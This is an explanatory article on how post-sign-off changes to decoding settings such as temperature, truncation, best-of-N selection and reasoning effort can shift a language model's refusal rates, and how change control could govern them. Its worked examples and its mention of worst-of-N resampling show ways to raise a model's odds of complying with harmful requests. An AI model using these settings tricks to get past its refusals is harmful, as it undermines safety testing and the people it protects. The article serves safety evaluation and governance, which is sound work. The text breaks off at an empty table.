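# Change control for decoding and sampling settings after a model's safety sign-off

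## Decoding settings and what a safety sign-off covers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training sets, yield a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and software around the model then picks one. The decoding settings are everything outside the weights and the prompt that determines how this software draws text from the probabilities: temperature, truncation, reasoning effort, selection among several finished answers, and some smaller controls. Developers test a model for safety under particular settings before they release it. Afterwards, they or others often change the settings, usually to save money or get better answers.

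When a decoding setting changes after the safety tests, do the results still apply? If they may not, who should notice, and what should they record and test before the change reaches users?

### From scores to a token

Suppose a user has asked a chatbot for something doubtful, and the model is about to produce the first token of its reply. For each token i the weights give a score zᵢ, also known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters here, as a divisor:

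pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the token scores unchanged. Lowering T widens the gaps between scores, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely, while raising it narrows the gaps and makes unlikely tokens more likely.

Truncation comes next. Top-k keeps only the k likeliest tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p; Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed it under the name nucleus sampling. Under either rule the software gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the survivors. If S is the set that remains, then for each token in S

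p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈S pⱼ

The table follows a toy vocabulary of five tokens, with invented scores, through a temperature of 2, then top-k with k = 4, then top-p with p = 0.85.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | At T = 2 | After top-k (k = 4) | After top-p (p = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 4 | 63.6% | 42.9% | 45.5% | 50.6% |
| "Sorry" | 3 | 23.4% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 30.7% |
| "That" | 2 | 8.6% | 15.8% | 16.7% | 18.6% |
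| "Sure" | 1 | 3.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 0 |
| "Step" | 0 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |

Finally, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose the token. A number below 0.506 gives "I", one from 0.506 to about 0.814 gives "Sorry", and anything higher gives "That". The software appends the token to the text, the model scores the whole vocabulary again, and the cycle repeats until a stop token or a length limit ends it. A 500-token reply takes 500 draws, each conditional on all the earlier ones.

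The row for "Sure" matters because a compliant answer might begin that way. The higher temperature triples its probability, and top-k raises it slightly more, because the probability of the excluded token "Step" is redistributed among the remaining tokens. (Holtzman and colleagues warned of this side effect when k is large enough to include poor candidates.) Top-p then removes "Sure", but only because it runs after top-k. Many samplers use this order, according to *LLM inference parameters*, a guide from Modular, which makes software for running models. If top-p runs first, the three most likely tokens total 84.6%, just short of the threshold, so "Sure" stays in and ends up with about a one in ten chance. A token can therefore be possible on one server and impossible on another with the same values of T, k and p.

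Truncation is meant to keep sampling from picking very improbable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model, under each of several decoding methods. Beam search, which looks for the continuation with the highest total probability, fell into loops, and one sample repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution drifted into gibberish. The researchers blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up too often. A fixed k handles the tail poorly because hundreds of tokens are reasonable in some contexts and only one or two in others, whereas the set that top-p keeps grows and shrinks with the context. Min-p, a later rule described in *Control the Temperature* (2025), keeps the tokens whose probability is at least a chosen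 fraction of the most likely token's. Its inventors wanted text to stay coherent at high temperatures. Current models are much better than GPT-2, but serving software still offers these controls.

### The remaining settings

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token. Providers usually label it temperature 0, although the temperature formula is undefined at 0. It suits tasks where consistency matters more than variety, such as classification, but it is known to produce repetitive text. Modular suggests starting temperatures from 0–0.2 for classification to 0.8–1.3 for creative writing, so different customers may run the same weights at opposite ends of the range.

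A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. With a fixed seed, the same request will often return the same text, which helps engineers reproduce a fault. However, a change in the hardware or in how the server batches requests can change the output.

Providers use repetition penalties to stop loops by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty stays the same however often a token has appeared, a frequency penalty grows with each occurrence, and the setting that many open-source servers call repetition penalty also counts tokens in the prompt. All three also discourage repetition that the text needs. Related settings cap the output's length, which limits cost, or make particular tokens more likely, less likely or impossible.

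Other settings act on whole answers. In best-of-N, the software draws N answers and returns the one that a selector scores highest. The selector may be a reward model (a second model that developers train to rate answers), a judge or a vote. Majority voting returns the final answer that the most attempts agree on, which works for arithmetic but hardly at all for essays. Providers accept the extra computation to improve quality; Modular estimates that five candidates take close to five times the generation work of one. Parallel test-time compute is the general name for running several reasoning attempts at once and combining them or choosing among them, as some "Pro" variants of released models do. It uses more computing power to improve quality, but the user waits much less than for one very long attempt.

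The last setting, reasoning effort, controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's API reference describes it as a constraint on reasoning and lists values starting with "none" and "minimal". Anthropic offers five levels from "low" to "max". Higher levels improve results on hard tasks but cost more and take longer. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that the token allocation behind each level changed between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5, and advises customers to test the levels again. A default also changed. Requests that don't mention thinking ran without it on Opus 4.8 but run with it on Opus 5.

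Settings also interact. On Opus 5, the cap on output length covers the reasoning and the visible reply together, so a customer who raises the effort setting without raising the cap may get a reply that is cut off.

### What a sign-off rests on

A safety sign-off is the decision, based on safety evaluations, that a model can be released or used. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes OpenAI's procedure for the gravest risks and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development. Staff run automated evaluations on a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a danger threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the measures meant to contain the risk and the evidence that they work. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes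 the decision and may do so without the group. A board committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests for everyday misbehaviour, such as help with petty fraud, as part of its wider safety work.

The scheme is in use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) places the model Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level, and says that stronger safeguards were needed. The finding concerned what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". Safety work also takes place before and after the decision to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that contain models during research, alignment tests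 and close monitoring during use inside the company, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. The company also wants the evidence to form a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as a comprehensive, structured and evidence-based argument about risk, though for now it calls that standard an aspiration.

However a company arranges the decision, the evidence behind it concerns more than the weights. Testers cannot tell whether a model is safe by inspecting its weights, so they send prompts, collect the responses and measure, for example, the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of responses to a test set that a judge labels as violating the safety policy. The whole process described above affects those responses, and safeguards often do too. Claude Opus 5, for instance, ships with classifiers that block some cybersecurity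 requests, and customers can have a blocked request run again on an older model.

The rate is therefore a function R(w, c, g, d) of the weights w, the prompts c, the safeguards g and the decoding settings d. A test at settings d₁ estimates R(w, c, g, d₁). Using that result to estimate R(w, c, g, d₂) requires a further argument that the difference between the two rates is small or in the safe direction.

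OpenAI uses the second kind of argument for capability tests. Its framework calls for testing at the highest-capability tier of system settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps) and a version of the model that rarely refuses. A model that cannot do something dangerous under those conditions presumably cannot do it under less capable settings. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound on the capability users may later extract, because extraction methods keep improving.

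This reasoning does not apply to refusals, because a model's tendency to refuse may not decline steadily as temperature or effort increases. No single setting is therefore the obvious worst case, and a test at the top of the range does not cover the rest. The version that hardly ever refuses may also be a separate variant of the model. One sign-off can then rest on tests of two or more configurations, only some of which resemble what users will get.

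The signed-off configuration is the combination of weights, prompts, safeguards and decoding settings to which the sign-off evidence applies. A careful sign-off includes a statement of its limits. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, and reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". A new default temperature or a selector added after the tests could well be such a condition.

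### Change control

Engineers in other fields have long used change control, which allows changes to an approved system only through a fixed sequence of steps. A standard account is the *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011) from NIST, the US standards institute. The practice starts from a baseline, a recorded and approved configuration against which engineers compare every later change. It covers settings as well as new software. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as excerpted on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* page, lists "configuration settings for system components" among the things to control.

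Suppose an engineer wants to raise a chatbot's default temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 because users complain of stale replies. She files a request, which the organisation records. Someone checks whether the rules exempt this class of change or approve it in advance. If they do, she may go ahead, though the documentation may still need an update. Otherwise, specialists assess how the change could affect the system's security (here one would add its safety), and then test it. A configuration control board, which has the authority to approve changes, reviews the results and decides. It may approve the change on condition that other protections are added with it. The request closes after the change goes live and staff verify that it works as intended.

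NIST also requires at least one authorised person other than the requester to vet each change, and says technical restrictions should prevent people from bypassing the process. Both rules matter for decoding settings because anyone with the right access can change them in a minute. Emergency changes may go ahead without the usual wait, but the board reviews them as soon as it practically can.

The last element is rollback, a prepared way to return to the earlier state. OpenAI requires it, along with authorisation, documentation, testing and approval, for changes to the systems around its High-capability models. The requirement is one of the company's security controls, which mainly address theft and intrusion, and it does not mention decoding settings.

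### Who can change a setting

Change control relies on an organisation that holds the baseline and controls access to the system. With language models, three parties can change a decoding setting, and often only one of them has seen the safety evidence.

The provider is the company that serves the model under its own name, often the developer that signed it off. It can change a default for every user at once, and it decides which settings its customers may change. Some providers now let customers change very few. On its own API for Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, fixes top-p at 0.95, the number of answers at one, and the presence and frequency penalties at zero. It does not let customers change the temperature either.

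Such a lock applies only on the API where the provider has set it. A third-party host, a company that downloads an open-weight model and serves it from its own machines, chooses its own software, defaults and limits. Even when two servers use the same name for a parameter, one may reject, ignore or implement differently a setting that the other applies. Modular advises engineers to treat settings as part of what they evaluate, "not as portable guarantees".

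The API user is the person or firm whose program sends requests to the model, and whose choices affect only those requests. Several leading models now let API users change fewer settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on the company's developer forum. However, GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none". Users can still set reasoning effort on many of these models, and doing so may well alter an answer more than a small change in temperature would.

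An intermediary between user and provider can also change which settings reach the model. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignored the reasoning-effort setting in requests to Claude 4.6 and later models until 22 June 2026, when it began forwarding the setting. A customer whose program had been asking for low effort would have started to receive low-effort answers that day, although neither Anthropic nor the customer had changed anything.

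## Why the same weights behave differently under another decoding procedure

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot outright how to break into a neighbour's house. The reply has only two possible first tokens, one that always leads to a refusal and one that always leads to compliance. (Real replies have many possible openings, and models sometimes change course halfway.) At a temperature of 1, the model refuses with probability 0.98 and complies with probability 0.02.

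### Temperature and truncation

With only two options, the softmax formula reduces to a rule about odds. A temperature of T raises the odds of compliance to the power 1/T:

odds of compliance at T = (0.02/0.98)^(1/T)

The probability of compliance is about 0.4% at a temperature of 0.7 and 4.8% at 1.3. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 therefore makes compliance about twelve times as likely, although the model still refuses about 19 times out of 20.

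A small change in a truncation setting can make compliance possible or impossible. If the refusal token has a 98% probability and the compliance token has 2% at T = 1, a top-p of 0.95 keeps only the refusal token, so the model can't comply. With top-p at 0.99, the refusal token alone falls short of the threshold, so the software also keeps the compliance token and restores the 2% chance of compliance.

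The two settings can also combine to produce a sudden jump in compliance. Suppose top-p is 0.95 and the software applies temperature first. Compliance stays at zero until the temperature reaches about 1.32, when the refusal token's share drops below 95% and compliance rises abruptly to 5%. A tester who tried temperatures of 1.0 and 1.3 would have recorded no failures.

Lowering the temperature can also make unsafe responses more likely. Suppose another user hides the same question in a short story about a burglar, and the disguise makes compliance the more likely branch, with probability 0.6. The model then complies every time under greedy decoding. The table shows both requests and the unsafe-response rate on a test set of 90 plain and 10 disguised requests.

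| Setting | Compliance, plain request | Compliance, disguised request | Unsafe-response rate, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| T = 0.7 | 0.4% | 64.1% | 6.8% |
| T = 1 | 2.0% | 60.0% | 7.8% |
| T = 1.3 | 4.8% | 57.7% | 10.1% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give its most likely response more often, which is safe only where that response is a refusal. On this test set, the best of the four settings is an intermediate temperature. Greedy decoding and T = 1.3 score almost the same, but under greedy decoding the model fails on the same ten prompts every time, while at T = 1.3 it may fail on any of the hundred.

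### What training fits

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model scores the replies, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected score. A penalty keeps the new model close to a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. If π is the new model's distribution over replies y to a prompt x, π₀ the reference model's and r the reward, training seeks the π that maximises

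E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over replies drawn from π, of log(π/π₀). It measures how far the new model has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The problem has a known exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take as their starting point:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The solution multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. Both terms of the objective are averages over replies drawn directly from the policy π, so the solution is the best policy for a service that returns one draw at a temperature of 1, without truncation or selection.

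Sampling the trained model at another temperature gives a different policy. If the temperature acts on whole replies, the result is

π₀(y|x)^(1/T) · exp(r(x, y)/(βT)), rescaled to sum to 1

so the change affects the reward factor and the reference model together. Suppose that before safety training the model complied with the plain request 60% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 2. Training brought the odds down to 1 to 49, so the reward factor must have divided them by 73.5. At T = 1.3 the same factor divides them by only about 27. A higher temperature takes back part of the training. A lower one strengthens the reward factor, but it also strengthens any leaning that the model had before training and that training failed to reverse, as with the disguised request.

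Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, describe the effect of low temperature in another way. They prove that raising the probabilities of whole replies to a power above 1 produces exactly the same policy as a further round of KL-regularised training with the model's own log-probability as the reward. This reward favours text to which the model already assigns high probability, and it does not measure safety. They also show that the gain in any target reward depends on that reward's covariance with the log-probability. In the example, safety and likelihood are positively correlated on the plain request and negatively correlated on the disguised one.

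Summarisation experiments support the idea that training suits some temperatures better than others. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts by several methods and sampled each result at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, was competitive at the two lower temperatures, but its scores dropped sharply at the two higher ones. The paper's own method, which trains a model to imitate best-of-N, clearly beat the standard RLHF algorithm at 0.25 and 0.5 but only matched it at 0.75 and 1. A developer comparing the methods at a different temperature could therefore have chosen differently. The scores measure summary quality, so they provide little evidence about the size of any effect on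 refusals.

### Tokens and whole replies

The formula for the tempered policy applies the temperature T to the probability of a whole reply. Serving software instead applies it to one token at a time and rescales the probabilities at each step. The two procedures differ, and *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes their supposed equivalence as a common misconception. A short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the difference comes from the rescaling. With α = 1/T, tempering whole replies divides every p(y)^α by the same constant, while token-by-token tempering divides it by a product of constants that depend on the tokens chosen along the way. The results agree only if that product is the same for every reply, which is rarely true.

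The difference can reverse the effect of a low temperature. Karan and Du give a two-token example, and a similar one works for the disguised request. Suppose the model has one stock refusal, with probability 0.4, and three ways to comply, with probability 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them.

- Token by token, the software squares the totals for the two branches, 0.4² = 0.16 for refusal and 0.6² = 0.36 for compliance. The model complies 69% of the time.
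- Over whole replies, the squares are 0.16 for the refusal and 0.04 for each of the three compliant answers, or 0.12 together. The model complies 43% of the time.

Tomihari and Sato derive that, for any two candidate tokens a and b, the odds of a against b under whole-reply tempering equal the token-by-token odds multiplied by exp((1 − α)(H(a) − H(b))). H is the Rényi entropy, which measures how widely the continuations after each token are spread. Here α is 2 and H is log 3 for compliance and 0 for the single refusal, so the factor is one third, which matches the figures above. If refusals are more formulaic than answers, as seems likely, the ordinary temperature setting does less to favour them than an analysis of whole replies would suggest.

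Whole-reply tempering takes a lot of computation because the software cannot compute the normalizing constant and has to approximate the tempered distribution. Karan and Du's sampler repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probabilities the model assigns to both versions. Without further training, the sampler brought models that had not undergone reinforcement learning close to the scores of versions that had on a set of mathematics problems, and it beat those versions on a programming test. A decoding procedure can therefore change what a model can do as well as how often it refuses, and a capability test that uses ordinary sampling may miss the difference.

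### Choosing among several answers

Selection has a larger effect on the example than any of the temperatures in the table. If a model complies with a prompt with probability p, and the software draws N independent answers, the probability that at least one of them complies is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For the plain request, with p = 0.02, the chance that at least one sample complies is 14.9% at N = 8 and 72.6% at N = 64. The selector then determines which answer the user sees. A reward model trained mainly to recognise helpful answers may score full compliance above a refusal. In that case it returns a compliant answer whenever one exists, which is 14.9% of the time at N = 8. A selector that scores refusals higher returns a compliant answer only if all eight samples comply, which happens about once in 39 trillion requests. On the disguised request, also at N = 8, the first selector would return a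 compliant answer 99.9% of the time and the second 1.7% of the time.

A majority vote behaves more like a low temperature. If the decision to answer were set by the majority of nine draws, compliance with the disguised request would rise from 60% to 73%, while compliance with the plain one would fall to nearly zero.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so applying it to an average rate can give the wrong result. An unsafe-response rate of 2% may mean that every prompt in the test set has a 2% chance of failing, or that 2% of the prompts always fail and the rest never do. With eight draws and a selector that scores compliance higher, the rate would rise to 14.9% in the first case and stay at 2% in the second.

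Researchers often describe the strength of selection by how far it moves the model's output, again as a KL divergence. For best-of-N, many papers gave the divergence as

log N − (N − 1)/N

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which those papers had assumed to be exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. In their counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when every individual reply is so improbable that the N samples rarely include duplicates. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but a stock refusal that comes up 98% of the time does not. Beirami and colleagues also showed that, when the selector's own reward decides the winner, the best-of-N answer beats a single draw from the same model at most N/(N + 1)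 of the time, or 89% at N = 8.

A small divergence is weak evidence of safety. At N = 8, the bound on divergence is 1.20. When we count only whether the model complies with the plain request, the divergence is 0.18 for the selector that favours compliance and 0.02 for the one that favours refusal. Both are well within the bound, yet the first selector raises the compliance rate and the second lowers it. A simpler and more useful limit here is that best-of-N can multiply the probability of any kind of answer by at most N, so eight draws cannot raise a 2% risk above 16%.

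### When the selector is wrong

A reward model learns from a finite set of human preferences and makes mistakes. As N grows, best-of-N sampling finds more answers that the reward model overrates, and it returns the one with the highest score. Over-optimisation is the point at which further sampling raises the returned answer's score but lowers its true quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts, used the proxies to select or train, and scored the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-N followed

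R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and its training data. The score rises, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Random error in the proxy cannot fully explain the decline. If the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average, only by less than the proxy indicated.

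More recent work connects the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that is proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more search brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and N up to 8,192. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality when the labels were free of noise, and slightly less when they were noisy. The returns to data are small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

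A provider that raises N from 8 to 64 and keeps the same reward model may therefore pass the peak. The provider would not see this in the reward model's scores, which keep rising.

### Is best-of-N a good method?

Theorists disagree about how serious this weakness is. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy in expected true reward. Leaving out constants and putting rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, their bound on the shortfall is

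C · log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers, and C measures how rarely the model produces the kind of answer the comparison policy gives. As N grows, the left-hand term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, but the right-hand term grows because more draws expose more of the reward model's errors. Even at the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.001, those orders are 0.01 and 0.001.

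Huang and colleagues propose an alternative that reaches the better rate. It accepts an answer with a probability that rises with the answer's score above a threshold, rather than always returning the top-scoring answer, so a single inflated score matters less. A separate parameter controls how cautious the method is, and drawing more answers does not push performance below a guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues' experiments were less clear-cut than their theory. On school mathematics problems, with a weak reward model and 8,192 candidates, best-of-N made the small model Phi-3-Mini 5.6% less accurate than single draws, while the cautious method left its accuracy about the same. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the cautious method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because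 the answers were either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal for such tasks.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that expected reward is often the wrong measure of success. Developers train reward models on comparisons between answers, which give no direct evidence for the numerical size of a reward, and doubling every score would not change which answer best-of-N returns. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons that a policy wins against a baseline, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it picks the wrong winner. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the cautious method from Block's 2025 work with other researchers can do arbitrarily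 worse.

In their reply, Sriraman and Block do not dispute that quality falls when N is too large. Their simple remedy is to draw N answers, keep the top N/M by score, and return one of those at random. M then limits how strongly the selector can favour high-scoring answers, however large N is. For the plain request and a selector that favours compliance, the model would comply 72.6% of the time under ordinary best-of-64, but only about 16% of the time if the software drew 64 answers and chose at random from the top eight.

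For safety, it matters a great deal whether best-of-N is judged by win rate or by expected reward. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier negative result relies on reward errors confined to a small set of improbable answers, and that such errors barely affect the win rate. A well-trained model's dangerous answers are also improbable. Suppose that selection slightly improves 99 answers in 100 and replaces the last with working instructions for a burglary. The win rate is 99%, but the expected reward may fall if the reward reflects the harm. The defence of best-of-N is persuasive for ordinary quality, but a high win rate is weak evidence that a model is still as safe after a selector is added.

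### Training for the procedure in use

Developers who know in advance which decoding procedure a service will use can account for it in training. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from the mismatch described above, that RLHF optimises single draws but many services then apply best-of-N or another procedure. The best policy for single draws is generally not the best one for generating candidates for a selector.

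The distribution that best-of-N produces shows why. Let c(y) be the share of the model's own answers that y beats. If no two answers tie, best-of-N returns y with probability

N · π(y) · c(y)^(N−1)

When a selector keeps the best of N = 4 answers, an answer near the top becomes four times as likely, a median answer half as likely, and one at the 25th percentile one-sixteenth as likely. Training that improves the poorest answers is largely wasted, because the selector discards them. But when an attacker sends the same harmful request N times and keeps the worst reply, which Balashankar and colleagues call worst-of-N, only the poorest answers matter.

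For any decoding procedure, there is provably a transformed reward for which ordinary KL-regularised training yields the best policy. Finding the exact transformation is impractical for large models, but a three-step method can approximate it.

1. For each training prompt, draw 100 answers from the reference model and replace the raw reward of a new answer with its rank among them, a number u between 0 and 1.
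2. Transform the rank to suit the procedure. For best-of-4 they used e^(10u), which gives nearly all the weight to the top answers. For worst-of-4 they used −e^(−10u), which heavily penalises the bottom ones.
3. Run standard RLHF with the transformed reward.

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM 2, using public sets of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and a set of Reddit summaries. Compared with the best existing method, it raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% for helpfulness and up to 8% for summaries, and the worst-of-4 win rate for harmlessness by up to 5%. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers and agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time, so the smaller gains are somewhat uncertain. The best transformation also depended on N, with e^(5u) doing better for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4, although both beat the older methods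 at every N tested.

Training a model for a particular decoding procedure makes its behavior depend more on that procedure. If a provider trains a model for best-of-4 sampling and later switches off the selector to save computing power, users will receive single, unselected answers from a model whose training did little to improve its weaker ones.

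## How far changed settings have moved measured safety

The burglary example used invented probabilities, so it shows that a changed setting can alter refusals, but not how much it does in practice. In 2023 a group led by Yangsibo Huang reported that changing only the decoding settings could raise some open models' share of harmful answers from almost zero to a large majority. Later studies mostly found smaller effects, and their results are often inconsistent with each other.

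How much a setting appears to affect safety depends partly on what researchers count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports a replication of the 2023 experiments on Llama 2 models. The share of single responses that a judge called unsafe barely changed across settings for the 13-billion-parameter chat model, but rose more clearly with temperature for the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger effect was that, at higher temperatures, more prompts had more than a negligible chance of drawing an unsafe response. A tester who samples each prompt repeatedly and counts only the worst response can therefore record a very high unsafe rate even when the single-response rate has barely changed.

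### Refusals that change from run to run

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tracked each of 876 harmful requests across repeated runs on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The requests came from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures and no truncation. A judge model then sorted the 70,080 responses into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

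The flip rate here is the share of prompts whose label changed at least once. Larsen also gives each prompt a stability index, the share of its n runs that received the most common label:

stability = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / n

A prompt with 14 refusals, four partial answers and two compliant ones scores 0.7, and Larsen counts anything below 0.8 as unstable. Over all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model, and 7% to 12% were unstable.

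Those figures combine the effects of temperature and chance. The next table gives the flip rate across the five seeds with temperature held fixed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

In every model, at least two-fifths of the increase came between temperatures 0 and 0.3. Moving a service from greedy decoding to a low temperature can therefore make refusals noticeably less repeatable, even though the provider may consider the change minor. Some prompts flipped even at temperature 0, probably because arithmetic on graphics processors can differ slightly between runs.

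Llama 3.1 8B flipped most at T = 1.0, but its rate of full compliance was also lowest at that temperature, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that the higher temperature produced muddled text that didn't properly engage with the request, in which case the low rate reflects worse answers rather than more caution.

The flip rate also depends on how responses are labelled. In Larsen's three-way scheme, a move from a refusal to a hedged partial answer counts as a flip. With only two labels, the average flip rate across the models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% when they counted as safe. These lower figures are closer to the ordinary idea of flipping, in which a model refuses in some runs and answers in others.

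Judging errors add more uncertainty. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,040 responses. They agreed on 89% of them, but most of the responses were plain refusals, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. Larsen calls this substantial, but the Llama judge found full compliance in only 1,417 of the 2,915 responses that the Claude judge labelled that way. When Larsen kept only the responses on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so up to about a third of the measured flipping may be noise from the judges.

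Many of the least stable prompts asked for copyrighted text. These made up about an eighth of the set, and 89% of them were unstable, whereas none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. The flip rates may therefore be a poor guide to requests about weapons. The test also did not include jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

### Temperature and the average rate

A larger experiment, reported in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), tested whether higher temperature and quantization worsen each other's effects on safety. Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. The experiment covered nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1.0, for 161 configurations and about 322,000 responses, and used six judge models. Here too, instability could grow without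 a large change in the average. In the more vulnerable models, the measure of decision instability rose sharply with temperature, reaching 53% at T = 1.0, even where the average unsafe-response rate changed only modestly.

In this experiment, quantizing the weights to four bits left the unsafe-response rate unchanged or lower in seven of the nine models. But it nearly doubled the rate, from 18.5% to 36.0%, in SmolLM3-3B, which was the weakest of the nine at the start. The combined effect of the two changes was mostly no larger than the sum of their separate effects.

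Some kinds of compression, however, can reduce measured safety. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals after compression of the cache where a server keeps intermediate results for the text so far. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%.

Five other groups varied temperature and reached different conclusions about the average:

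- Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, studied reasoning models, and ran their decoding sweep on two small versions of DeepSeek-R1.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, used two models from the same family after giving them extra safety training with a method called PreSafe.
- Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared two temperatures on models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. Such fine-tuning often weakens refusals.
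- Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, swept one version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model.
- Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 3,150 prompts in ten languages, ten times each, to 16 models through their developers' APIs. They tried up to four combinations of temperature and top-p per model.

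| Study | Models | Measured effect of higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
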